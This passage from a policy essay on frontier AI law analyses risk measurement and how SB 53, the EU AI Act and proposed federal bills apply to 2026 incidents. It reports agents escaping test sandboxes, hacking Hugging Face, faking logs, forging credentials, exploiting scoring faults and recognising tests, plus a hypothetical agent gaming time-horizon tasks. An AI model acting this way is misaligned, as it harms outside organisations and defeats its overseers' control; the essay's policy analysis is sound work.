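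Guidance appears to help the people who have to classify AI systems under the Act. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not*, gave 78 employees of an international company an online tool that turned the Act's categories into a series of questions. They watched 11 of the employees use it and recorded how the other 67 used it on their own. The employees had difficulty with the legal definitions and the Act's scope, but clear explanations and practical examples made the task significantly easier. The company had over 100,000 employees, so a small firm without legal experts might find the task harder.

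### Measuring help with biological weapons

Better legal wording cannot show what a model can do. Wang and colleagues explain why abilities are easier to test in a system with one task. Siftwell, the imaginary program that scores job applicants, can be tested on past applications it has never seen. The testers know what to measure and which kinds of input to use, and a second team can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers often use sets of questions meant to represent a broad ability. A high score on an exam about viruses, for example, doesn't show that the model can help someone grow a virus.

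Hong and co-authors measured that help more directly in a randomised trial of 153 novices in a biology laboratory, some with AI models from 2025 and others with only the internet. They found no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole core sequence of tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without.

This is the right kind of comparison for a law on misuse. But if the groups were about equal in size, the percentages represent only four and five people. A standard calculation puts the true effect of AI between a reduction of about 9 percentage points and an increase of about 6, with 95% confidence. An increase that large would nearly double the number of novices who succeed. The calculation is rough because so few people succeeded, but it shows that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

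A larger trial would help, but it would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Recruiting and supervising them would take time, and developers would probably release better models before the results were ready. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training. They might gain less from a model because they know more, or gain more because they can follow its advice.

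The trial was too inconclusive to show whether the 2025 models gave novices substantial help, so the outcome would depend on whether the regulator or the developer had the burden of proof.

### Measuring cyberattacks

Cyber ability is easier to test because a model can attack a copy of a computer network without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran cyber evaluations using simulated attacks in 2026. Regulators can use tests like these to learn whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, and testers can give successive models the same network to see whether the models are improving.

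A success rate still needs careful interpretation. Suppose Larkspur's model breaks into a simulated company in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. Even a 20% rate would be serious if attackers could keep trying, because ten independent attempts would give them an 89% chance of at least one success. But a real company's security staff might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest, which a simulation without such staff would not show.

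The test also doesn't measure catastrophe as the law defines it, because breaking into one simulated company doesn't show that a model could cause a billion dollars of damage. To estimate that, a regulator would need to know how many real networks have the same weakness, how quickly their owners could repair it and whether criminals have access to the model.

Simulated attacks are useful for deciding when a developer should add safeguards or limit access, but they are much weaker evidence that a model will cause a catastrophe.

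### Measuring loss of control

To assess the risk of loss of control, a regulator needs to know whether a model could escape human control and whether it would try. One widely used measure, the time horizon, addresses part of the first question. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives an agent tasks that take a skilled person different lengths of time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it would have a 50% chance of succeeding.

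METR produced three incompatible time-horizon figures for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An invented example shows how a single set of results can lead to different figures. Suppose testers give an agent 20 attempts at tasks of each length. Sometimes it completes the task, sometimes it fails, and sometimes it gets full marks by exploiting a fault in the scoring program:

| Length of task for a person | Completed properly | Exploited the scoring | Failed |
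|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 64 hours | 2 | 10 | 8 |

If the testers count the exploits as failures, the agent's success rate falls from 60% at 4 hours to 30% at 16 hours, so its time horizon is about 6 hours. If they exclude those attempts, it succeeds in 6 of the remaining 12 attempts at the 16-hour tasks, so its time horizon is 16 hours. If they count the exploits as successes, it succeeds in 60% of even the longest tasks, and its time horizon is more than 64 hours.

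A law that imposed extra duties above 10 hours would cover this agent under two of the three methods. The testers could defend any of the three, depending on whether they wanted to measure how well the agent does honest work or how capable it is of achieving its goals. Legislators would have to specify a method before setting a threshold.

Even an undisputed time horizon would not show whether the agent is likely to disobey. An agent that can work for 16 hours may follow instructions more reliably than a less capable one. For a regulator worried about loss of control, the 22 attempts in which the agent exploited the scoring may be more informative than the time horizon.

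Testing whether a model would misbehave is harder still, because researchers have found evidence that models can recognise some tests. Suppose 1 in 10 new models would try to get around their developers' controls, and a test catches 80% of these dangerous models when they don't know it is a test. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. But if 60% of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 32% of them, and a model that passes has a 7% chance of being dangerous, not much lower than the original 10%.

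A regulator usually doesn't know how often a model recognises tests, so it can't tell which of these figures is closer to the truth. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning that some models write out before answering, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down. The American exemption for deception during tests designed to provoke it spares companies from reporting every successful experiment, but it also excludes the setting in which researchers are most likely to notice deception.

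### The missing methods

In the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan argues that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement, or even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. Researchers can run useful tests of cyber ability, but a law also needs companies and regulators to agree on which tests to accept.

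The blueprint would have CAISI, the government's AI testing body, develop methods with help from the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but warns that whoever writes a test largely decides what counts as dangerous. For example, if Larkspur persuaded CAISI to count only attempts made without extra software tools, its model might stay below a limit that it would exceed if an attacker added such tools. She wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say over the text.

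Timing could make this worse, because the blueprint, like the FRONTIER Act, might displace state laws before the federal replacement is ready. Khan also doubts that officials will quickly define a "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

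Khan's objection is strong against duties that depend on a test score, such as a rule that a model must stay below a certain level of risk, but much weaker against other parts of frontier law. She considers transparency reports ready to introduce because the companies already publish them, and thinks whistleblower protection is easy to legislate because lawmakers can follow other statutes. Neither requires measuring loss of control, although a whistleblower law still has to state which dangers an employee may report.

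### Making vague words more precise

Legal standards often begin vague and become clearer as judges apply them. Drivers must take reasonable care, and judges have worked out over centuries of cases what that means on an icy road or near a school. "Material" has a similar history in American securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about a possible merger, the Supreme Court said whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court used the same approach for SB 53, Larkspur's second lawyer would have the better argument, because a risk of 20,000 deaths could be material even if its probability were small.

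AI law may become clearer more slowly than the law on car accidents, because thousands of car accidents reach the courts each year, while AI catastrophes are rare. Because incident reports are confidential, one company may not learn how officials classified another's incident. California could help by publishing anonymised examples that explain why an incident did or did not count. The AI Act is also much newer than Europe's medical device rules. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that those rules also sort products into risk classes, but have decades of regulatory practice behind them.

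Agencies can also update technical rules without waiting for a court. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary for AI Security to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year. An organisation seeking a licence to verify developers' safeguards would have to explain its tests and how it would keep them up to date, and could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on these decisions. It makes sense to leave such details to agencies, since Congress is poorly placed to decide how many attempts a hacking test should include.

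An agency cannot change a binding rule quickly. Khan notes that American law requires public consultation and a reasoned explanation, which slows revision but makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private. California's yearly review of definitions covers only frontier models and their developers. It considers whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered and whether outsiders can check. The same questions would be useful for "loss of control", but the review doesn't cover that term.

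### How much evidence to wait for

Some critics would delay rules until the evidence is better. Casper and co-authors warned in 2025 that demanding conclusive evidence first delays action. That delay could be long, because the biology trial left a wide range of possible effects despite its careful design, and developers have since improved on the models it tested.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser make a related argument in The Regulatory Review. They compare waiting for certainty to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up, and point out that a government can change a rule that turns out to be wrong. They admit this is hard in practice, because legislators often struggle to reach a compromise and then prefer to leave it alone. A temporary rule can therefore last much longer than the uncertainty that justified it.

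The amount of evidence a government needs should depend on what it wants to do. Suppose a disaster would cost 50 billion dollars. Delaying Larkspur's model would cost 500 million dollars and certainly prevent the disaster, so the delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. An extra month of outside testing during development would cost 5 million dollars and prevent half of such disasters, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.02%. Evidence too weak to justify the delay could therefore still justify the testing.

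This is a reply to critics who want proof of danger before any regulation, but it doesn't justify every rule called precautionary. A company should not lose a valuable product because of one ambiguous score, especially if a better test is available.

### What a workable test would need

A legislature could state the danger and the consequences in the statute, and let an agency write the test. For a rule on biological misuse, the agency would have to settle several things before the testing began:

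1. **The comparison.** People using the model should compete with similar people using public sources, so that the test measures what the model adds.
2. **The conditions.** The rules should fix the time, tools and number of attempts, and whether the model's safeguards are switched on.
3. **The doubtful results.** Testers should decide in advance how to count an attempt in which someone cheats or the equipment fails.
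4. **The margin of error.** The report should give a range as well as a single figure, and the law should state what happens when the range includes the limit.
5. **The repeat.** A second team, which the developer did not choose, should be able to run the same test.

Suppose the law lets a model increase novices' success by at most 5 percentage points. If a trial's estimated range for the increase is entirely above 5, the developer must hold back the model or add safeguards and test it again. If the range is entirely below 5, the developer can release the model. If the range includes 5, the developer could release the model to vetted laboratories while a larger trial continues. The 2025 models in Hong and co-authors' trial would be in this last group, because their range ran from about −9 to +6 percentage points.

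A limit like this is not yet workable for loss of control, because a model might behave well only during the test. A regulator could instead test the company's defences. Larkspur's staff could secretly have an agent attempt 100 forbidden actions, such as opening a restricted file or contacting an outside server, and record how many the monitoring system caught and how long it took to shut the agent off. This test doesn't require knowing the model's goals. It would still miss some dangers, since a capable model might find ways to hide that Larkspur's staff had not thought to try.

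## Whether the 2026 incidents fall under rules that list specific risks

AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computers without permission in 2026. Applying the legal definitions to these incidents can show which harms the lists leave out.

### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to attack practice software in an isolated environment. Instead they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mainly between 11 and 13 July. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board that other agents had set up without permission,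 and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. It adds that the events did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the hacking test. No person chose the target, so the attack was not misuse. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

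OpenAI's fuller account in August makes it hard to accept Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part. Fortune had quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, because the agents acted outside OpenAI's control for days. The international safety report uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The incident doesn't meet that definition, because OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

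### Three sets of rules applied to one attack

No court has decided how any of these rules apply to the attack. An asterisk marks an answer that is an interpretation of a rule's wording, not an official decision. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so its column is hypothetical.

| Question | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rules cover OpenAI? | Yes* | Yes for released models, but probably not for the internal model that led the attack* | Yes, in the top tier* |
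| Did they list the risk? | Yes, as a cyberattack without human oversight and as evading the developer's control* | Yes, as offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control* | Yes, as in California* |
| Did the harm reach the threshold? | No* | Probably, because a serious cybersecurity breach is enough* | It didn't have to, because any loss of control counts* |
| Did OpenAI have to report it? | No, according to a state official | Probably for the released model's part in it, within five days* | Yes, within 72 hours* |
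| Could anyone have ordered a halt? | No* | Not before 2 August* | Yes, the Secretary of Commerce* |

The attack was on California's list of dangers, but California didn't require a report because the attack did too little harm. It didn't kill fifty people, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests property damage anywhere near $1 billion. California's separate category for loss of control requires a death or bodily injury. Legislators chose this limit deliberately. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that late amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". The amendments spare officials from reading about harmless faults, but officials may learn of a dangerous fault only after it has hurt someone.

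The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would cover the attack because it includes any "loss of control of such model".

In Europe, whether the rules cover the attack depends on which model carried out each part. An internal research model led the attack, and the AI Act doesn't apply to testing before a model reaches the market. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. KQED contrasts Sol with a "pre-release" model, which implies that Sol was already available to customers. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches as well as stolen model weights, so OpenAI probably had to report Sol's part. It makes little sense for a regulator to learn only about the smaller part of an attack, and the harm to Hugging Face was the same whichever model caused it.

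The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models or restrict their models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could have halted even the internal model after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. But OpenAI only linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, so a first report made within 72 hours of that discovery could have arrived as late as 23 July. An order at that point would have been too late to prevent the attack, though it might have prevented another.

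### The exemption for evaluations

A model's deception of its developer is the only kind of incident that SB 53 makes reportable without any injury or catastrophe. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in AGORA's copy of the law.

KQED reads this as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Mission Local similarly describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. Both descriptions leave out the words "designed to elicit this behavior". The behaviour is deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The exemption is more naturally read as covering a test designed to elicit deception of the developer, but not a hacking test in which the model unexpectedly deceives its developer.

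There is also evidence of deception. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents also forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services on 13 July. Both look like deceptive techniques against the developer, although OpenAI could argue that forging credentials is only hacking, which the agents were asked to do in the test.

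The behaviour also began before the test. Agents left their first messages on OpenAI's systems during a training run in May, when nobody was evaluating them. Even the broader reading of the exemption would not cover those messages, though they may not have been deceptive.

KQED describes a test that shows how hard the line can be to draw. In April, a researcher testing an unfinished version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, asked it to escape from a sealed-off computer and send back a message. The model did both, then built its own route to the wider internet without being asked. If it had lied about building that route, one lawyer could argue that the lie happened in a test designed to provoke an escape. Another could reply that the test ended once the model had done what the researcher asked.

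The risk requirement gives OpenAI a better defence than the exemption does. OpenAI could argue that the incident didn't materially increase the chance of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, because the agents were trying to get test answers and it found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The opposing argument is that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that nobody ordered, and the next target could be a hospital. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions no human directed. That makes it harder, though not impossible, for OpenAI to claim that the incident showed no increase in risk.

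Jonathan Snow, an official at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His conclusion is defensible if he meant the risk requirement, but weak if he relied on the exemption. He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their analysis, so the state has good reason to reconsider the question.

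The FRONTIER Act has the same exemption, but it matters less there because the bill counts loss of control separately. Anthropic's proposed framework copied both the exemption and California's rule that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it probably would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack either.

A better exemption would cover deception only if its effects stay inside the test. Researchers could then provoke lies without reporting each one, but a company would have to report a model that deceived it and then affected anyone outside the test. This would also remove a reason to label a risky training run an "evaluation".

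### When did OpenAI discover it?

Reporting deadlines begin when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI's investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, but in late May another team at the company had noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant these events were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and that its agents also accessed other outside systems.

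If a company counts as discovering an incident when any of its teams sees it, and if forbidden internet access counts as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by early June, more than five weeks before the attack. Officials could then have asked whether it was safe to continue. If a company discovers an incident only when a senior manager understands it, poor internal communication postpones the deadline. A law could avoid this by starting the reporting period when any employee responsible for safety or security sees the evidence.

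The outside investigation can't establish what OpenAI knew in May. METR and Redwood examined only 7 to 13 July according to Fortune (2026), or 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated the incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, which could cover the earlier period and whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework. Failing to follow it would violate SB 53 even if the attack itself was not reportable.

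California had other ways to hear about the attack, but none was reliable. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. But when the company announced the breach on 16 July, nobody had yet connected it to OpenAI's models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a channel through which developers normally send summaries of internal risk every three months, but these cover only the assessments that the companies have chosen to make.

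*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what to do about them, and says that California needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Information about an attack by hundreds of agents is the kind of evidence the law was meant to collect, but in this case the public got it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish it.

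OpenAI now wants California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would fit the attack much better than a threshold of 50 deaths. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after improving its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

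### Anthropic, Meta and a German website

Anthropic announced in July that its models had breached three outside organisations. Engadget writes that the models "broke out of their testing environments", while Mission Local reports only that they gained unauthorised access to outside production systems.

Whether the FRONTIER Act would clearly require a report depends on how the models got out. If a model got around its restrictions, Anthropic lost control of it, and the Act would clearly require a report. If Anthropic's staff accidentally connected a hacking test to real computers, the model may have been doing what they told it to do. The mistake was then human, and the Act would not clearly require a report, even though the three organisations suffered a breach in either case.

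Two other cases have fewer public details. Mission Local reports that Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these three cases. The other answers below are interpretations of the wording:

| Question | Anthropic: three organisations | Meta: outside systems | OpenAI: German website |
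|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rules cover the developer? | Probably | Probably, although Meta didn't sign the EU Code | Yes in the US, but in Europe only if the model was on the market |
| Did they list the risk? | Yes, if the attacks lacked human oversight | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Did the harm reach the threshold? | Not in California, possibly in Europe | Not in California, possibly in Europe | Not in California, possibly in Europe |
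| Did the developer have to report it? | Not in California, possibly in Europe, and under the FRONTIER Act if it was a loss of control | The same | The same |
| Could anyone have ordered a halt? | Only under the FRONTIER Act | Only under the FRONTIER Act, or in Europe from 2 August | Only under the FRONTIER Act |

The first row is less certain for Anthropic and Meta than it looks. Both have enough revenue to count as large developers, but SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI's May count of such models included none from either company. Whether a company is covered can therefore depend on figures that outsiders have to estimate.

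The EU's AI Act might not cover an attack on a German website. Its duties for general-purpose models depend on where a company offers the model, and a model that OpenAI kept for internal tests was probably not on the European market. The website's owner could still rely on Germany's anti-hacking laws or sue for damages.

The laws would differ more if an agent took personal information. Suppose that during a test, an agent got into a government health insurance portal and read 5,000 patients' records. Even if a court treated each patient's loss of privacy as $1,000 of lost property, the total would be $5 million, or 0.5% of California's threshold. In Europe, the incident could be reportable as a violation of fundamental rights if the model was on the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would again depend on whether the developer had lost control.

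### A single death

Some serious harms are not on the lists. One example is the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who was a heavy user of a Character.ai chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a lawsuit over his death.

His death would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. It was one death, and it didn't involve a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime by an unsupervised model or an escape from control. If chatbots contributed to 60 such deaths in a year, a court would probably treat them as 60 separate incidents, so they would not meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths in a single incident.

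Europe's AI Act goes further by prohibiting systems that exploit a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Its definition of a serious incident for the most capable models also includes serious harm to one person's health. But someone would still have to establish that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when a teenager may also have been lonely or ill.

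Adding suicide to SB 53's list would not solve the problem, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company can make an engaging role-playing chatbot with a model trained on far fewer. The danger comes from how the company designs the product and whether it lets children use it, so a rule for companion chatbots makes more sense.

### Harms from combinations

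A longer list of risks would not help with harms that no single system causes. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that risk-based rules assume legislators can identify a danger in advance, trace its cause and reduce it without changing much else. Paz thinks this assumption fails for AI because companies, users and regulators keep reacting to one another, so a harm can emerge from their interaction even if each part looks acceptable.

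Hiring software is a good example. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten instead rely on Siftwell, the imaginary program that scores CVs, and it makes the same 30% of good applicants score too low everywhere, the chance is 30%. Among 100,000 good applicants, the number rejected by all ten rises from about 1 to 30,000. An inspector who visited any one employer would find a 30% error rate in both cases.

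The Hugging Face attack also involved agents acting as a group. OpenAI concluded that the message board let them pool their work and achieve far more than any of them could alone. Some agents dropped their own tasks to help the group, and one that had doubts went ahead after another agent told it to. A developer who tested each agent separately could miss this behavior. SB 53's list would still cover a catastrophe caused by such a group, so the incident is better evidence for testing agents together than against listing risks.

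Paz also argues that regulation often moves harm instead of removing it. For example, a company could split a high-risk product into parts that each fall outside the category. Companies may become good at paperwork while their products remain dangerous. An exemption for "evaluations" could encourage this. But Paz argues from how complex systems behave in general, which can't establish how much harm moves in a particular case. A rule that prevents 100 injuries and causes 20 elsewhere is still worth having.

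He proposes that regulators map how organisations and systems affect one another, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as they learn. Regulators could have found the problem with Siftwell by simulating the hiring market. But a simulation would not establish what Siftwell's maker must do, and a court can't fine a company for being part of a harmful pattern unless a law defines the company's duty.

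### Leaving the rest to other laws

Supporters of short lists reply that other laws should deal with these harms. A frontier law that covered every problem with AI would need a regulator that understood viruses, teenage mental health and hiring. Garcia's lawsuit led to a settlement without a law that listed suicide as an AI risk. Anthropic's framework would preserve state laws and ordinary lawsuits outside the areas that Congress specifically takes over, and complying with the framework would not give a company immunity from them.

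SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue for penalties but gives private parties no right to sue a developer for violating its safety duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Even if the incident involved a risk that SB 53 lists, Hugging Face would therefore need a different law to claim compensation. One option is the federal hacking statute, but how to determine what an AI system intends is unsettled under that law.

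The reply is convincing for a harm with an identifiable victim and a company that could have prevented it. It is less convincing about preventing the next harm, because a lawsuit starts after the injury and a settlement binds only the parties who sign it. Other chatbot companies learn that they might have to pay, but no court has told them what makes a product safe for a 14-year-old. The legal scholar whose article appeared in Homeland Security News Wire calls rules for particular technologies crucial but not enough alone. Legislators who leave a harm off a list of frontier AI risks should at least be able to name the law that covers it.

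Rules that list specific risks may not protect the applicants whom Siftwell rejects everywhere. Each employer can show that its error rate is no worse than before, and discrimination law helps only if the mistakes fall on a protected group. An employment regulator could first find out how many employers use the same program. If most do, it could require a second, independent check on rejected applicants, whether or not anyone had classed the software as dangerous.

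## Whether targeted rules are too lenient

A law can target the right danger and still require very little of the companies that create it. Critics of targeted regulation say this happens so often that narrow laws mainly protect companies. One test of this criticism is whether a weak rule would become stronger if it covered everyone. A duty to write a safety plan that nobody checks would be just as weak if it applied to every AI company, so the problem is how the rule was drafted. But if a dangerous product goes unregulated because it falls just outside a definition, a broader law would cover it, and the leniency does come from targeting.

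### What California and New York gave up

California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, would have required much more of developers than SB 53 does:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully before training starts | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Optional |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company follows its own framework |
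| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's fines for a model that cost $100 million in computing could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom thought the bill was too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). He vetoed it and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which helped shape SB 53.

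The shutdown duty would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, even though its loss sounds the most serious. OpenAI could already switch off its agents, but did so too late because it hadn't understood what they were doing. The duty also applied only to copies under the developer's control, so it would not have covered a model that strangers had downloaded. The loss of the audit is more serious, because an outside auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

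The ban on releasing dangerous models also matters because a court would have decided what the vague phrase "unreasonable risk" meant. Under SB 53, the company decides how much risk to accept, and the state can only hold it to that decision.

New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act no longer required yearly audits when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version had no shutdown duty, but it prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed that prohibition.

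Legislators can weaken a bill without making it more targeted. SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, so it would have applied to very few companies. Legislators kept that narrow scope but weakened the duties the bill imposed.

Supporters of targeted rules can reply that a strict bill has no effect if it is vetoed. Suppose a strict bill would prevent half of all serious incidents but has a one in ten chance of becoming law. On average it would prevent 5% of them, half as many as a mild bill that prevents 10% and is certain to pass. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 for its "respect for technical reality", according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. The compromise would be a mistake if it ended demand for stricter rules, but Illinois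 has since approved a law that requires audits.

### How Anthropic's draft bill would stop a model

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic said the draft translated its June framework into legislative language. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

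Most of the criticism was about the power to stop a dangerous model. If the government wanted to stop one of Larkspur's models, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. The Commerce Department concludes that the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
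2. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. It has to make its own detailed case, including why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe.
3. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or to any independent evaluator, and considers how much the order would harm Larkspur, its users and the public.
4. If the department has proved its case, the judge can halt the model's release or its use inside the company.

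Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that parts of the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The imbalance is probably smaller than it sounds, because a judge who has found an imminent risk of catastrophe has already thought about what could happen if the model keeps running.

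Proving that no alternative would work looks like a bigger obstacle. Suppose Commerce believes that Larkspur's model can help people make a virus, and Larkspur offers to add a filter. The department would have to show that the filter would fail, but Larkspur would hold most of the evidence. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, makes the related point that the government would probably be able to see inside the company only through the evaluator that the company picked.

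Anthropic's draft bill takes its figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53. That law uses them to help determine which dangers a company must plan for and report, whereas the bill uses them to limit when the government can act. If Larkspur's model were about to help someone poison 40 people, Commerce could not ask for an order under the bill. This leniency comes from targeting, since a lower threshold would cover more dangers.

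Mowshowitz argues that an incident like the Hugging Face attack would not trigger anything under these thresholds. He seems right that it would not lead to a model being blocked, because the agents did limited damage and Commerce would have struggled to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. But it seems the incident would have to be reported. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The draft is stricter than SB 53 on this point.

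### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer and its models. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

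That condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer could still hire a different evaluator next year. Suppose Larkspur is one of an evaluator's five clients, each of which pays it $4 million a year. If Larkspur leaves after a harsh review, the evaluator loses a fifth of its income. There are so few frontier developers that it may not find another client.

The draft has no licences or standards for evaluators, who would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. A licence could counter this pressure if an evaluator risked losing it for careless work. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their verifiers, but those verifiers would need a government licence.

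The draft also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators later, or to define what counts as a safe model. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed", but its own draft would leave most updates to Congress, which has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

These are faults in how the bill is drafted. If the bill required a hundred thousand companies to hire unlicensed evaluators, the evaluators would have the same reason to please their clients, and there would be many more of them to supervise.

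### A weak rule that displaces other rules

A weak federal law usually does little harm if stronger laws still apply. But the draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though not those on child safety. It would also prevent every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model.

Calvin thinks the provision goes further and would stop state courts from suspending a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. On his reading, a state judge might be able to halt a model that endangered ten people but not one that endangered ten thousand. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked courts to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. If Congress had passed the draft, OpenAI could have argued that state courts had no power to grant that request on grounds of catastrophic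 risk.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, pointed out that the draft does not meet Anthropic's own condition for displacing state law, which is that the federal law be at least as strong as the company's June framework. He considers the draft weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, for example on reporting deadlines.

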